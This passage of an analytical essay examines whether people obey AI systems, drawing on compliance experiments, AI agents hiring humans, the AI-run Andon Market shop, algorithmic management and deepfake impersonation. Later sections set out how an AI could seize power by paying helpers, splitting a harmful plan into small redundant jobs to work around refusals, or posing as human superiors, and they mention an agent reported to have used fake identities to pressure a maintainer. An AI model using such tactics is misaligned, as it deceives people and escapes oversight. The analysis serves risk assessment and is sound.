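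In two of the experiments, Cao and colleagues varied whether the robot or the human had power and how they justified it. They based the justifications on the leader's competence and on the fairness of the procedure that had put it in charge. Some participants got an explanation that made the arrangement look legitimate, some got one that made it look illegitimate, and some got none. People complied more with a robot when its power looked legitimate.

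In the remaining experiment, participants formed their own view of the leader. They considered a robot leader less legitimate than a human one and complied with it less, and in the statistical analysis, the lower legitimacy explained the lower compliance. On its own, that analysis could have the order backwards, because participants who ignored the robot for some other reason might have called it illegitimate afterwards to justify themselves. The other two experiments reduce this concern because the researchers controlled the explanation that people received.

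The results about competence are harder to interpret, because following a leader that is good at the task is also a sensible way to get the right answer, as with Barnard's authority of leadership. A participant may adopt a competent robot's figure for the same reason she would adopt a calculator's. A fair appointment does little to show whether the leader's figures are accurate, so an effect of fairness is better evidence that people care about the right to command.

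Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their attempts to change how legitimate the leader seemed were relatively weak, which may explain why some of the participants' attitudes changed less than their behaviour did. They also studied only the power that comes with an assigned role and control of resources.

### Why both results can be true

The experiments by Suri and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues varied different things, although the first might seem to show that people do not care whether a machine gives the orders, and the second that they do. Participants in the coins task had no leader. They saw a rule on a screen and a line of text naming its author, who could neither reward them nor see what they did, so they had little reason to wonder whether ChatGPT was fit to lead them. Cao and colleagues created a leadership position and then gave people reasons to accept or reject whoever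 held it.

The tasks also involved different kinds of compliance. People can wait for a plus sign without giving up an opinion, but participants in an allocation task have formed their own view of the answer and must decide how far to move towards the leader's. The leader's right to decide matters more when participants think the leader is wrong.

In the coins task, who set the rule could also make only a limited difference. When Suri and colleagues asked about other people's disapproval, 35% of those given ChatGPT's rule said they would follow it in every case and 18% said they never would. If those answers were sincere, any effect of changing who set the rule would have to come mostly from the remaining 47%.

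The source of a rule may matter little even when it is human. Suri, Gächter, Kube and a fourth researcher had earlier attributed the rule to the experimenter, a supporter of the participant's own party, a political opponent or a stranger, and compliance hardly changed. Participants probably did not think that allies and opponents both had a right to command them. They were more likely following the rule because it was a rule, much like Engel's driver at the red light.

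This counts against the sceptic's view that people follow commands only from sources they accept. Most participants paid to obey someone with no evident claim on them. But the sceptic can reply that the researchers had a real claim on them.

### Obeying the machine or the people behind it

In all of these experiments, a university or a research team had put the machine there. The person in the file-renaming study who kept working for a small robot knew that scientists had invited her, given her the task and introduced her to Jim. The prods referred to what the experiment required and to the data that "we" still needed. If she obeyed because she thought the researchers wanted her to carry on, the robot was using delegated authority, as the accounts clerk's payment system does when the manager has approved the payment.

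Cormier and colleagues noticed this themselves, writing in a passage quoted by IEEE Spectrum that people may deflect the authority role from the robot to a person. The later finding about autonomy is weak evidence for the same idea. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no evidence that participants cared whether the robot made its own decisions or a person steered it, and someone who is really obeying the researchers has no reason to care.

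Some evidence suggests that the researchers' authority doesn't fully explain why people obeyed the robot. The researchers backed the human experimenter and the robot equally, yet people obeyed the robot barely half as much. Something about the robot itself made them less willing, whether its size, its voice or the fact that it was a machine.

Some researchers have tried to separate the robot's request from the experiment. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants completed a task on a computer and were told that the experiment was over. While they waited for their credits, either a short or a tall robot came into the room with a tablet that displayed an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The researchers measured compliance by how many questions the participants agreed to answer. This design is better than having the robot speak in the middle of the study, but the participants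 were still in the researchers' room, waiting for credits that the researchers owed them.

In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of a robot that people comply with because it seems to have abilities worthy of respect, without attributing its authority to any outside person or organisation. Such authority would be much closer to Weber's charisma, or to what Barnard called authority of leadership, than any authority Jim had.

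Whether people are obeying the software or the firm behind it makes little difference to a firm that wants its workers to follow a scheduling system, but it matters a great deal when an AI acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Milgram's volunteers stopped when two authorities disagreed, and a system whose authority came entirely from its owner would probably lose most of it once the owner publicly told everyone to ignore it. To do that, the owner would need to know that something was wrong and be able to reach people without going through the system.

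Low stakes may also raise compliance and hide differences between sources, because people who lose little by obeying have little reason to refuse or to think about who is giving the order. Following ChatGPT's rule cost at least $1.20, but the study paid out on only one of four parts, chosen at random. If each part had the same chance, the expected cost was about 30 cents. Suri and colleagues say that moral consequences might change their result, and that people might care more about the nature of the rule setter when somebody has to answer for the outcome.

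The file-renaming task was a greater burden, at 80 minutes of tedium, and people obeyed the human much more than the robot. The gap between humans and machines may grow with the stakes, but that is a guess, because the two studies also differ in almost everything else, including whether the machine had a body and whether anyone was there to argue with.

Small orders are still worth studying because many of the orders Barnard put in the zone of indifference are no more demanding than waiting 12 seconds, and harmful plans can consist largely of such steps. The coins task shows that a small order can work even when the named source has no office or threat behind it. The task does not measure how many people would obey an order to disable a fire alarm or cancel a colleague's entry pass.

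### What a questionnaire can establish

Some people may be more willing than others to obey a machine. *When Humans Obey AI* presents a ten-item questionnaire for measuring this, the Obedience to AI Scale, developed in six studies with 972 participants. The answers fall into two related groups, one about whether AI has legitimate authority and the other about deferring to it. This roughly matches the difference between legitimacy and compliance.

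Each person's answers to the items were consistent with one another, and scores were reasonably stable when people retook the test a week later. Higher scorers tended to think less critically when using AI and to see more human qualities in it. They were also less agreeable and scored higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The authors suggest that people can come to obey AI through either submissiveness or a wish to dominate or exploit.

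In the last study, a chatbot running on GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-rolling task. Those with higher scores on the scale were more dishonest. This is encouraging because the scale predicted what people did as well as what they said. But people with Dark Triad traits may cheat more readily whoever suggests it, and some may have been glad of the excuse. The correlation alone doesn't show which participants cheated for these reasons and which felt bound to obey.

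Researchers can use a questionnaire to rank people and help explain why they differ, but not to estimate what share of the public would follow a particular order. An average score of 3 out of 5, for example, does not translate into a percentage of people who would do as a chatbot told them. The questionnaire would be most useful in an experiment that tests whether the people who say AI has legitimate authority are the ones who obey it when nobody else is backing the order.

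### Taking away the sponsor

To separate the machine's authority from its sponsor's, an experiment would have to give people the same order with and without the sponsor's support. Suppose a transcription firm hires 2,400 people online for an hour's typing. It pays each of them in full when the hour ends, so nobody is waiting for money. Then a message tells each worker to retype the first page, although it is already correct. The retyping takes about ten minutes, is unpaid and has no obvious purpose.

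The researchers would assign the workers at random to six groups of 400:

| Group | Who sends the message | What the firm has told workers beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody; the page just stays open | Nothing |
| B | An AI system, as an order | Its instructions are the firm's instructions |
| C | An AI system, as an order | It does not speak for the firm |
| D | An AI system, as a polite request | It does not speak for the firm |
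| E | A person, as an order | Her instructions are the firm's instructions |
| F | A person, as an order | She does not speak for the firm |

In groups C, D and F, the firm would also tell workers that it will not find out whether they do what the message asks. It should not tell them to ignore the message, because that would be an order too, and the experiment would then measure whether they obeyed the firm.

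The gap between B and C measures how much the firm's backing adds to the effect of the machine's order. The gap between C and A measures the order's whole effect without that backing, which could include the effects of curiosity and ordinary politeness. Group D, which gets a polite request from the machine instead of an order, controls for these. If the machine has authority of its own, its order should work better than its request, because only the order depends on a right to command. Comparing B with E shows whether a human's order works better than the machine's when both have the firm's backing, and comparing C with F shows whether it does when neither has it.

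Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of workers retype the page in group A, 15% in D, 18% in C and 60% in B. The firm's backing would then account for 42 points, and the machine's own right to command for three at most. With groups of 400, the experiment would reliably detect a gap of about eight points, but a gap of three could not be distinguished from chance. A result like this would strongly support the sceptic's view. If C came close to B instead, the sceptic would have to explain why people did pointless unpaid work for a machine that nobody had put in charge of them.

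Some workers would not believe the firm when it disowned the system, so the researchers should ask everyone afterwards who they thought wanted the page retyped and whether it would have been wrong to ignore the message. The researchers should still include every worker in the main comparison, because dropping some because of their answers would undo the benefit of random assignment. They would also need an ethics committee's approval to hide the purpose of the job, and would have to explain it at the end.

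A second round could use an order that seems to hurt somebody. The message would tell the worker to mark an invented colleague's correct page as wrong, and the worker would be led to believe that this cost a real colleague a £2 bonus. Barnard would expect compliance to fall in every group, since the order looks contrary to the firm's purpose. If compliance fell to almost nothing in group C but stayed high in group B, people would be willing to wrong a colleague on a machine's orders only while they believed the firm wanted them to.

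## AI systems that hire and manage people

Few people would retype a correct page just because a machine told them to, but many would do it for £10. An AI with money could therefore get people to do things without having any right to command them. In Graves's example, an AI hires a man to put a cat in a carrier. He would not be accepting its authority, just as a baker does not accept the authority of the people who buy his bread.

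This refutes the sceptic's second premise for anything an AI can pay people to do. How much that includes depends on whether the AI can describe the job in advance, check the result, and find people who believe they will be paid.

### A price for a task, a wage for a day

Delivering a box to 14 Mill Lane by noon is a job that is easy to price and check. Most work in a shop is harder to specify in advance. The owner doesn't know in the morning whether she will need someone to fill shelves, mop up a leak or calm an angry customer, so she hires an assistant for the day and decides what the assistant should do as the day goes on.

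Simon distinguished employment from a sale in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). A seller promises a particular thing for a particular price, whereas a worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose, within limits, what work to assign.

Suppose the assistant would do any one of three jobs for £90. One will be worth £150 to the owner today and the other two nothing, but she won't know which until noon. If she has to choose at nine, she has a one-in-three chance of picking the right job, so the deal is worth only £50 to her on average and she won't pay £90 for it. If she can wait until noon, the deal is worth £150, and any wage between £90 and £150 leaves both of them better off.

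Money can therefore buy limited authority as well as tasks, as Weber allowed when he wrote that authority can begin with a free contract. A hired assistant has agreed to follow some, but not all, of the instructions he hasn't heard yet. The benefits that keep a person in an organisation, which Barnard called inducements, can widen the range of instructions he will accept, but only to a point. An AI that pays by the task can remain a customer, but if it wants an assistant, it has to be a boss whose instructions he will keep following after he takes the job.

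### Strangers for hire

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, invites AI agents to hire people for jobs in the physical world. People can post jobs through a web page, programs can post them directly, and the site holds the payment until the work is done. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs that were publicly visible on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. Apart from two joke offers of about a million dollars, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000.

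Of the 303 jobs, 99 (32.7%) came in through the channels meant for programs. A person can also use those channels, or tell a program exactly what to post, so these jobs were not necessarily posted by autonomous AIs. Some of the 99 do look automated. One account, which went by "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times, posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them. Programs can also use the web page as a person would, so the true share of automated jobs may be higher than a third. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, takes an investigation by the journalist Eva Wolfangel in the German newspaper *Die Zeit* to show that the whole story of AI agents hiring people was untrue. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bursts of automated posting, but nobody has shown that an AI thought of any of these jobs by itself.

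The workers had no way of knowing either, because the site labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that came through the programs' channels. Taking one of these jobs therefore did not mean accepting a machine as an employer. But the workers had signed up to a site called RentAHuman, which advertised AI employers, and by the site's own count 539,000 people had done so within two weeks. Evidently, many people do not object in principle to being paid by a machine.

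Very few applicants got work. Mehta and Deshkumar's figures conflict. They write that 295 of the 303 jobs were at least partly filled, but their breakdown lists 168 jobs as still open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 is probably the number of workers hired, which would be 2.4% of the 12,049 places on offer. Elsewhere they put the share of places filled at 0.8%. They also give two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. Whichever figures are right, there were at least 100 applications for every place filled. The site listed 37 jobs as completed but had no record of anyone being hired for 35 of them.

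One explanation is that the people or programs posting jobs took the work without paying. One of the two researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid. One trial isn't enough to tell how common this was. Another explanation may be that new marketplaces often have far more sellers than buyers.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, did no better when he spent two days looking for work on RentAHuman (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, Ars Technica, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he offered himself at $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. He then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, but got no reply. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf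 of an AI startup.

Rogers felt tricked into advertising a company he had never heard of, and ignored Adi's next message. By the following day the agent had sent him ten more, sometimes only half an hour apart, asking whether he had delivered the flowers. Futurism's *Boss Moves* adds that it then wrote to his work email. His last attempt, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, turned out to be advertising for another AI company and also failed.

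Adi offered more than four times the site's median pay, but its messages had no effect. Rogers had a salary elsewhere, no colleagues on the job and nothing to lose by not replying. A poorer man might have delivered the flowers, but he would have done it for the $110, and the ten messages would have annoyed him as much as they annoyed Rogers.

A few weeks after the launch, Futurism's *Liberation Day* found that the typical job on the site was holding up a sign in public. A man at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo held one saying that an AI had hired him to hold it. The company's later profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, lists more useful work, such as filming household chores to train robots and taking photographs in shops. A buyer can still describe these jobs in a few lines and check them from a photograph.

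### Luna's shop

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, opened Andon Market in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, a $100,000 budget, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

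Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff approve significant purchases.

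Luna advertised for shop assistants on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had no retail experience and initially hired two people.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. When one of them remarked that he couldn't see its face, it answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" According to The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna said it wouldn't open a job advertisement by saying that an AI ran the shop, because this would confuse people and put good candidates off. If Luna was right, the hiring is poor evidence that people will knowingly apply to work for a machine. The fact that the people it hired stayed is better evidence that people will work for one. Felix Johnson, one of the first two hires, told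 a reporter that he had been wary because of AI scams and was "a little jarred" to find that an AI had hired him.

Luna made several mistakes as a manager. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking somebody to come in. It also scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours, and changed the schedule only after discussing it with the team. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale.

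Luna's longest lapse was its failure to enforce its own rules on lateness. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes how Luna wrote an employee handbook after somebody asked whether the shop had any rules, then forgot it existed. Under the handbook's attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could bring a written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone on a Sunday. Luna excused the lateness every time, and once wrote that it was no problem at all and that the shop would simply open when the employee got there.

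Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning. The company then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and Luna recommended parting ways. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. On 14 August, the company announced it as the first dismissal by an AI boss that it knew of. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* quotes the announcement, in which Andon Labs also said that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 and that most models would have done the same.

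Luna had given permission for all this lateness, so it was not defiance. An order more clearly failed when the employee, alone in the shop, sent a message about popping out and coming back soon. Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave," and told the employee, if already outside, to "turn around and come right back now." The camera over the front door showed an empty shop with the door open. The employee may not have read the message in time. Either way, Luna could watch the shop and report to the Board, but it could not physically stop the employee from leaving.

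Another employee, who had worked there since April, told Pirate Wires (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had. The dismissal didn't disturb him, since he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna was failing to make money.

The staff of a second Andon Labs business, a café in Stockholm, seem to have treated their AI manager, Mona, with good-humoured contempt. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. It then bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Barnard thought that people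 lose respect for anyone who shows ignorance of their working conditions, and this is a fair example, although the baristas kept making the coffee.

Andon Labs legally employs all of these people and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, someone at the company sorts out the wages. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and adding, "For now." This arrangement protects the workers, but it makes the shop a weak test of an AI's authority. An assistant who restocks a shelf when Luna tells him to may be doing it for the company that pays him, and one who ignores Luna may do so because he knows that only the company can fire him.

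Some of the shop's troubles suggest how much depended on the people behind Luna. Two doctors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, came in June to buy something. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the shop assistant to accept any form of payment. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and their mugs arrived broken.

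An AI that relies on paying people also needs an income. After five months, Luna's balance had fallen to $61,186, enough for about eight more months at that rate. An SFGate reporter visited the shop in September, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relayed the story, described it in the headline as having no customers and nothing useful for sale. In April, Luna had told KTVU that it could make a profit within three months (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). A more competent system might earn plenty of money, and Andon Labs moves Luna to newer models as they come out. One shop with a handful of staff is little evidence of what such a system could do.

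### Drivers, couriers and warehouse workers

Far more people take instructions from simpler software. A ride-hailing app offers a driver a trip, gives him a few seconds to accept, shows him the route and calculates his pay. It also records how often he declines trips and how passengers rate him, and the company may close his account if his ratings fall too low. In a warehouse, a handset shows a worker which item to fetch next and times her. Researchers call this algorithmic management, and millions of people work under it.

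Most people managed by software do most of what it tells them. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers for *Working with Machines* (2015), one of the first studies of the subject. Drivers accepted most of the trips they were offered, partly because they could lose their accounts if they declined too many. They paid less attention to the maps that showed where fares were temporarily high, since there was no penalty for ignoring them and the high fares had often ended by the time the drivers arrived.

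The drivers also learned to get round the software. One who wanted a break without losing an hourly bonus parked among other drivers' cars so that the app would send passengers to them instead. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that people delivering for Amazon near Chicago had hung smartphones in trees outside the depots and shops where orders originated. The system offered jobs to the nearest phone, so a phone in a tree had an advantage over one in a car park down the road. These workers were trying to get more work, not rejecting anyone's right to command.

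Small victories like these may even keep people working. For *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), Lindsey Cameron studied ride-hailing over seven years and drove for a company herself. Some drivers followed the app's suggestions and others tried to manipulate it. Both groups felt they were making choices and getting good at the job, so both kept driving. Cameron concludes that the constant small choices produce consent, although the company decides what the choices are. Sharp would have counted both following the app and trying to manipulate it as cooperation.

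Warehouse software can go further than Luna did. In a letter published by The Verge in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon said that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in just over a year. The company said that supervisors could override the system. Luna forgot its own rules for months, but the warehouse system tracked productivity without such lapses because counting parcels takes no judgement.

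When workers have resisted together, they have usually made their demands to the company rather than trying to influence its software. In 2022, employees at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted 2,654 to 2,131 to form a union that would bargain with Amazon. The pace of work was among their complaints. Some couriers for the delivery company DoorDash tried to influence the software directly by urging one another to decline every order worth less than $7. They reasoned that if enough couriers refused a low-paying order, the system would have to raise the pay. This kind of strike has the same weakness that Hardin's prisoners faced, because any courier can gain by taking an order that the others decline.

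Companies that manage workers through software have often denied giving them orders. Uber argued in the British courts that its drivers were independent businesses to which it passed bookings. In 2021 the Supreme Court disagreed, noting that Uber set the fares, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips and used passengers' ratings to decide whom to keep. An offer that a driver could not often decline without penalty looked to the court much like an instruction. A customer who pays for tasks can therefore become something like a boss, without saying so, by recording and penalising refusals.

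This history is strong evidence that people will take instructions from software, but much weaker evidence that an AI could command people by itself. The drivers know that there is a company behind the app, and they can complain to it, sue it or picket its offices. The software's authority comes from the company, which can withdraw it. A 2024 European Union directive on platform work requires a human being to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

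### Danger money

Money seems to work less well when a job becomes dangerous. Machiavelli complained in *The Prince* that mercenaries had no reason to stay on the battlefield except a small wage, which was not enough to make them willing to die for their employer. Deep-sea divers and loggers do take dangerous work for pay, but they usually know roughly what the danger is, and they or their families can sue if the employer doesn't pay.

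Someone who helps an AI do something illegal has neither advantage. No court will enforce a contract to commit a crime, and an AI without legal standing cannot be sued anyway. If the AI promises to pay afterwards, the helper has to trust it and may not be paid, as happened to the Instagram follower. If it pays in advance, the helper can keep the money without doing the work.

A promise to pay after victory also loses value when victory looks less likely. Suppose an AI offers a police officer £100,000 to stay at home during an attempt to seize power, payable if the attempt succeeds, and he considers the risk of punishment as bad as losing £30,000. While he thinks the attempt has a 60% chance, the offer is worth £60,000 to him and he accepts. If he comes to think the chance is only 20%, the offer is worth £20,000 and he reports for duty. Other officers make the same calculation, and each one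 who returns to work lowers the chance of success for the rest. Support that depends wholly on such a promise is therefore most likely to disappear when the AI needs it most. Supporters who believed in the AI's right to rule might stay longer, which is why Weber thought rulers never willingly relied on self-interest alone.

Yet an AI may not need people who would stay loyal in danger. One job on RentAHuman paid $60 an hour and involved pretending to be another person in job interviews and daily team meetings. A companion listing for that job attracted 72 applicants. A request for help with one-time passcodes, which protect online accounts, attracted 79. The median job on the site attracted 29. These two examples are hand-picked, another suspicious job got only eight applicants, and people who apply for a job may not go on to do it. Still, dishonesty alone did not keep people away when the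 danger seemed small and the harm would fall on someone else.

### Dividing a plan into small jobs

A buyer can also hide a plan's danger by hiring a different person for each part. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven related jobs that asked people to telephone a public library and report the answers to an automated system. At least one asked for the opening hours. The calls were probably harmless, but a burglar would want the same information, and the caller could not have told the difference. Another job, perhaps a joke between friends, asked somebody to be outside a particular place in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink for someone.

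In 2017, two young women smeared a substance on the face of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died of nerve agent poisoning soon afterwards. Both women said that men had been paying them to play pranks on strangers for a video show, and that they had thought this was another prank. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against both. If their account is true, a person can carry out even the final step of an assassination believing it is harmless. But the plan also needed people who knew its purpose to make the poison, rehearse the pranks and choose the day. An AI that wanted no humans knowingly involved would have to do that work itself.

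Dividing a plan into separate jobs also makes it easier to work around refusals. Suppose a plan has 12 jobs, and each worker has a 95% chance of doing the job assigned. If the AI hires one person for each job, all 12 get done about 54% of the time (0.95¹²). If it hires two for each, without telling either about the other, a job fails only when both workers fail to do it, and the whole plan succeeds about 97% of the time. At $25 each, the second set of workers costs $300. A ruler who passes an order down a chain of officials can't add backups so easily, because a post such as chief of police has only one holder.

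Each extra worker an AI hires is another person who may become suspicious. If, for illustration, each worker independently has a 2% chance of noticing something and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 22% with 12 workers and 38% with 24. A report also matters only if someone connects it with the other jobs. A police officer who hears that a stranger paid a man to ask about library opening hours will probably not open an investigation. The company that runs the hiring marketplace is better placed to notice the pattern, because it has records of all the jobs if the AI uses a single marketplace.

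Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple filters for signs such as requests to share passwords or to continue the conversation on another app. The filters flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, with one false alarm. They worked because the people behind the suspicious jobs made little effort to hide what they wanted. If someone divided a plan carefully into separate jobs, such filters would find nothing, so a marketplace would have to check who was paying for the jobs and what they would accomplish together.

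Splitting a plan into jobs therefore means that each person has to accept only his own job, not the whole plan. This helps a lot when the jobs are few, short and open to anybody, but not when they require a particular position. A stranger paid $25 cannot cancel an entry pass or sign a warrant, and the officials who can are likely to know enough about their work to notice when something is odd.

Long projects are also harder to hide from the people doing them. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge in Tennessee helped enrich uranium, and most of them did not learn what it was for until the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. They must have known that the project was large and secret, but they put up with not knowing its purpose because their own government was running it, in a war that most of them wanted to win. The secrecy therefore depended on the government's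 authority. Workers who noticed that an anonymous buyer had been paying them for two years to operate guarded machinery would probably have asked more questions.

A plan to seize power faces a further difficulty because everybody eventually finds out about it. Before then, a driver who delivers a crate to a government building can assume it contains printer paper. Once an attempted takeover is in the news, he can't assume the next crate is harmless. From then on, the AI needs people who will keep helping even though they know what the work is for, or machines that can do the work without them.

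## Giving orders under a false human identity

A stranger paid $25 cannot cancel an employee's entry pass, but a clerk who can might do it for a caller he believes is the head of security. If the caller is an AI system, it gets the pass cancelled without having any authority of its own. This could happen even if the sceptic is right that nobody accepts an AI as entitled to command, and that people follow commands only from sources they accept. The clerk accepts the head of security's authority and mistakenly believes that is who is calling.

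An AI could arguably borrow authority by posing as a human superior, because few people in a large organisation know everyone who can give them orders. They go by signs of office such as a uniform, a job title, an email address or a voice. People seldom check these signs, since they are nearly always genuine and checking takes effort and may annoy a real superior. Whoever can copy the signs can use the obedience that the organisation has spent years building up.

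### Uniforms and telephone calls

In October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long prison record, put on the uniform of a captain in the Prussian Guards and took command of several soldiers he met in Berlin. He led them to the nearby town of Köpenick, where he arrested the mayor and confiscated 4,002 marks from the town treasury. He then changed back into civilian clothes and disappeared, but the police caught him within two weeks.

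The soldiers already obeyed captains, so Voigt did not have to persuade them that he deserved their obedience. The mayor had a further reason to cooperate, because Voigt's first forged order had given him real armed men, who were now in the mayor's office to enforce the next one. His success also shows a weakness in what Weber called legal authority. Because people obey the office, they can accept a new tax inspector the day she starts, but they can also accept an impostor who has only the uniform.

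An impostor can get people to obey by telephone, without wearing a uniform. Milgram's volunteers mostly disobeyed when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, but nurses were far more obedient in a study that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published in 1966. A man rang nurses on duty, gave the name of a doctor they had never met, and asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He promised to sign for it later. The drug was fictitious, its label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules forbade nurses to act on such an order. Of the 22 nurses, 21 began to carry it out before an observer stopped them. When Hofling's team described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would not give the drug.

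In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson found that only two of 18 nurses complied with an order for an excessive dose of Valium, a drug they knew well, when they were free to talk to colleagues as usual. Both studies were small, but the fall in compliance from 95% to 11% is too large to put down to chance. Because Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the nurses' access to colleagues, we can't tell which change mattered more. Either could plausibly have reduced compliance, since knowing the usual dose helps a nurse recognize a wrong order and having colleagues nearby lets her check it with them.

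For at least ten years from 1994, a man telephoned restaurants and grocery shops in the United States, said he was a police officer, and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. People in 30 states reported more than 70 such calls. Barnard would have put an order like this well outside anyone's zone of indifference, and a real police officer would not give it. The managers who complied apparently trusted the caller's supposed police authority more than their own judgement of the request. Nobody knows how many others hung up, so these reports do not give a success rate.

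In the best-known case, at a restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in 2004, the call lasted for hours. The hoax ended when a maintenance man refused to take part and the assistant manager phoned her own boss, who had been asleep, not on another line with the caller as he had claimed. A jury later acquitted the man arrested for the call, although the police said the hoaxes stopped after his arrest.

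### Cloned faces and voices

AI has made more signs of authority easy to copy. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with convincing fakes of the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, and stopped suspecting fraud. The employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Colleagues had probably protected the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study, but the fraudsters had faked the colleagues on this call.

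In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the people responsible included a political consultant and a magician who was paid $150 to make the recording. The consultant was fined $6 million. Nobody has established how many voters stayed home because of the call.

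More prominent targets have been harder to fool. In the summer of 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the U.S. secretary of state, in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. U.S. officials said the attempts failed. A foreign minister has staff who can call the State Department, and may also know what Rubio would and would not say.

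People chose the victims of these frauds and decided what to ask for, while AI supplied a face or a voice. Nobody has publicly identified whoever posed as Rubio, but nothing suggests that a program acted by itself. The cases therefore provide evidence about the people who receive forged orders, but little about whether an AI would plan such a fraud. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

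Most impersonation for money still takes the form of an email like the one telling the accounts clerk to transfer the funds today. American authorities call this business email compromise. The criminal poses as an executive, a supplier or a lawyer, sometimes using a real account he has broken into. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 24,768 complaints of this kind and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Complaints of government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and the losses rose from $406 million to $798 million.

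Only 135 of the complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, and they accounted for $30 million, or 1% of the losses. That share is surely too low. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the FBI's analysts counted a complaint as involving AI only when the person complaining had mentioned it, and someone who pays a false invoice usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. But even if the true share were many times higher, the totals would show how well impersonation works with plain text. Losses from business email compromise were already $2.95 billion in 2023, before most of the current tools existed. So far AI seems to have lowered the cost of impersonation more than it has expanded what impostors can do.

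### Whether people can hear the difference

People on the telephone have little besides a voice to tell them who is speaking, and several teams have tested how well they judge it. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service, then played listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said yes every time when both recordings came from one real person, 83% of the time when one of the two was a clone, and 11% of the time when they came from two people with similar voices. The 11% figure shows that listeners were not saying yes to everything. Nobody had warned them that some of the voices might be artificial, and an employee who answers the phone at work usually has no warning either.

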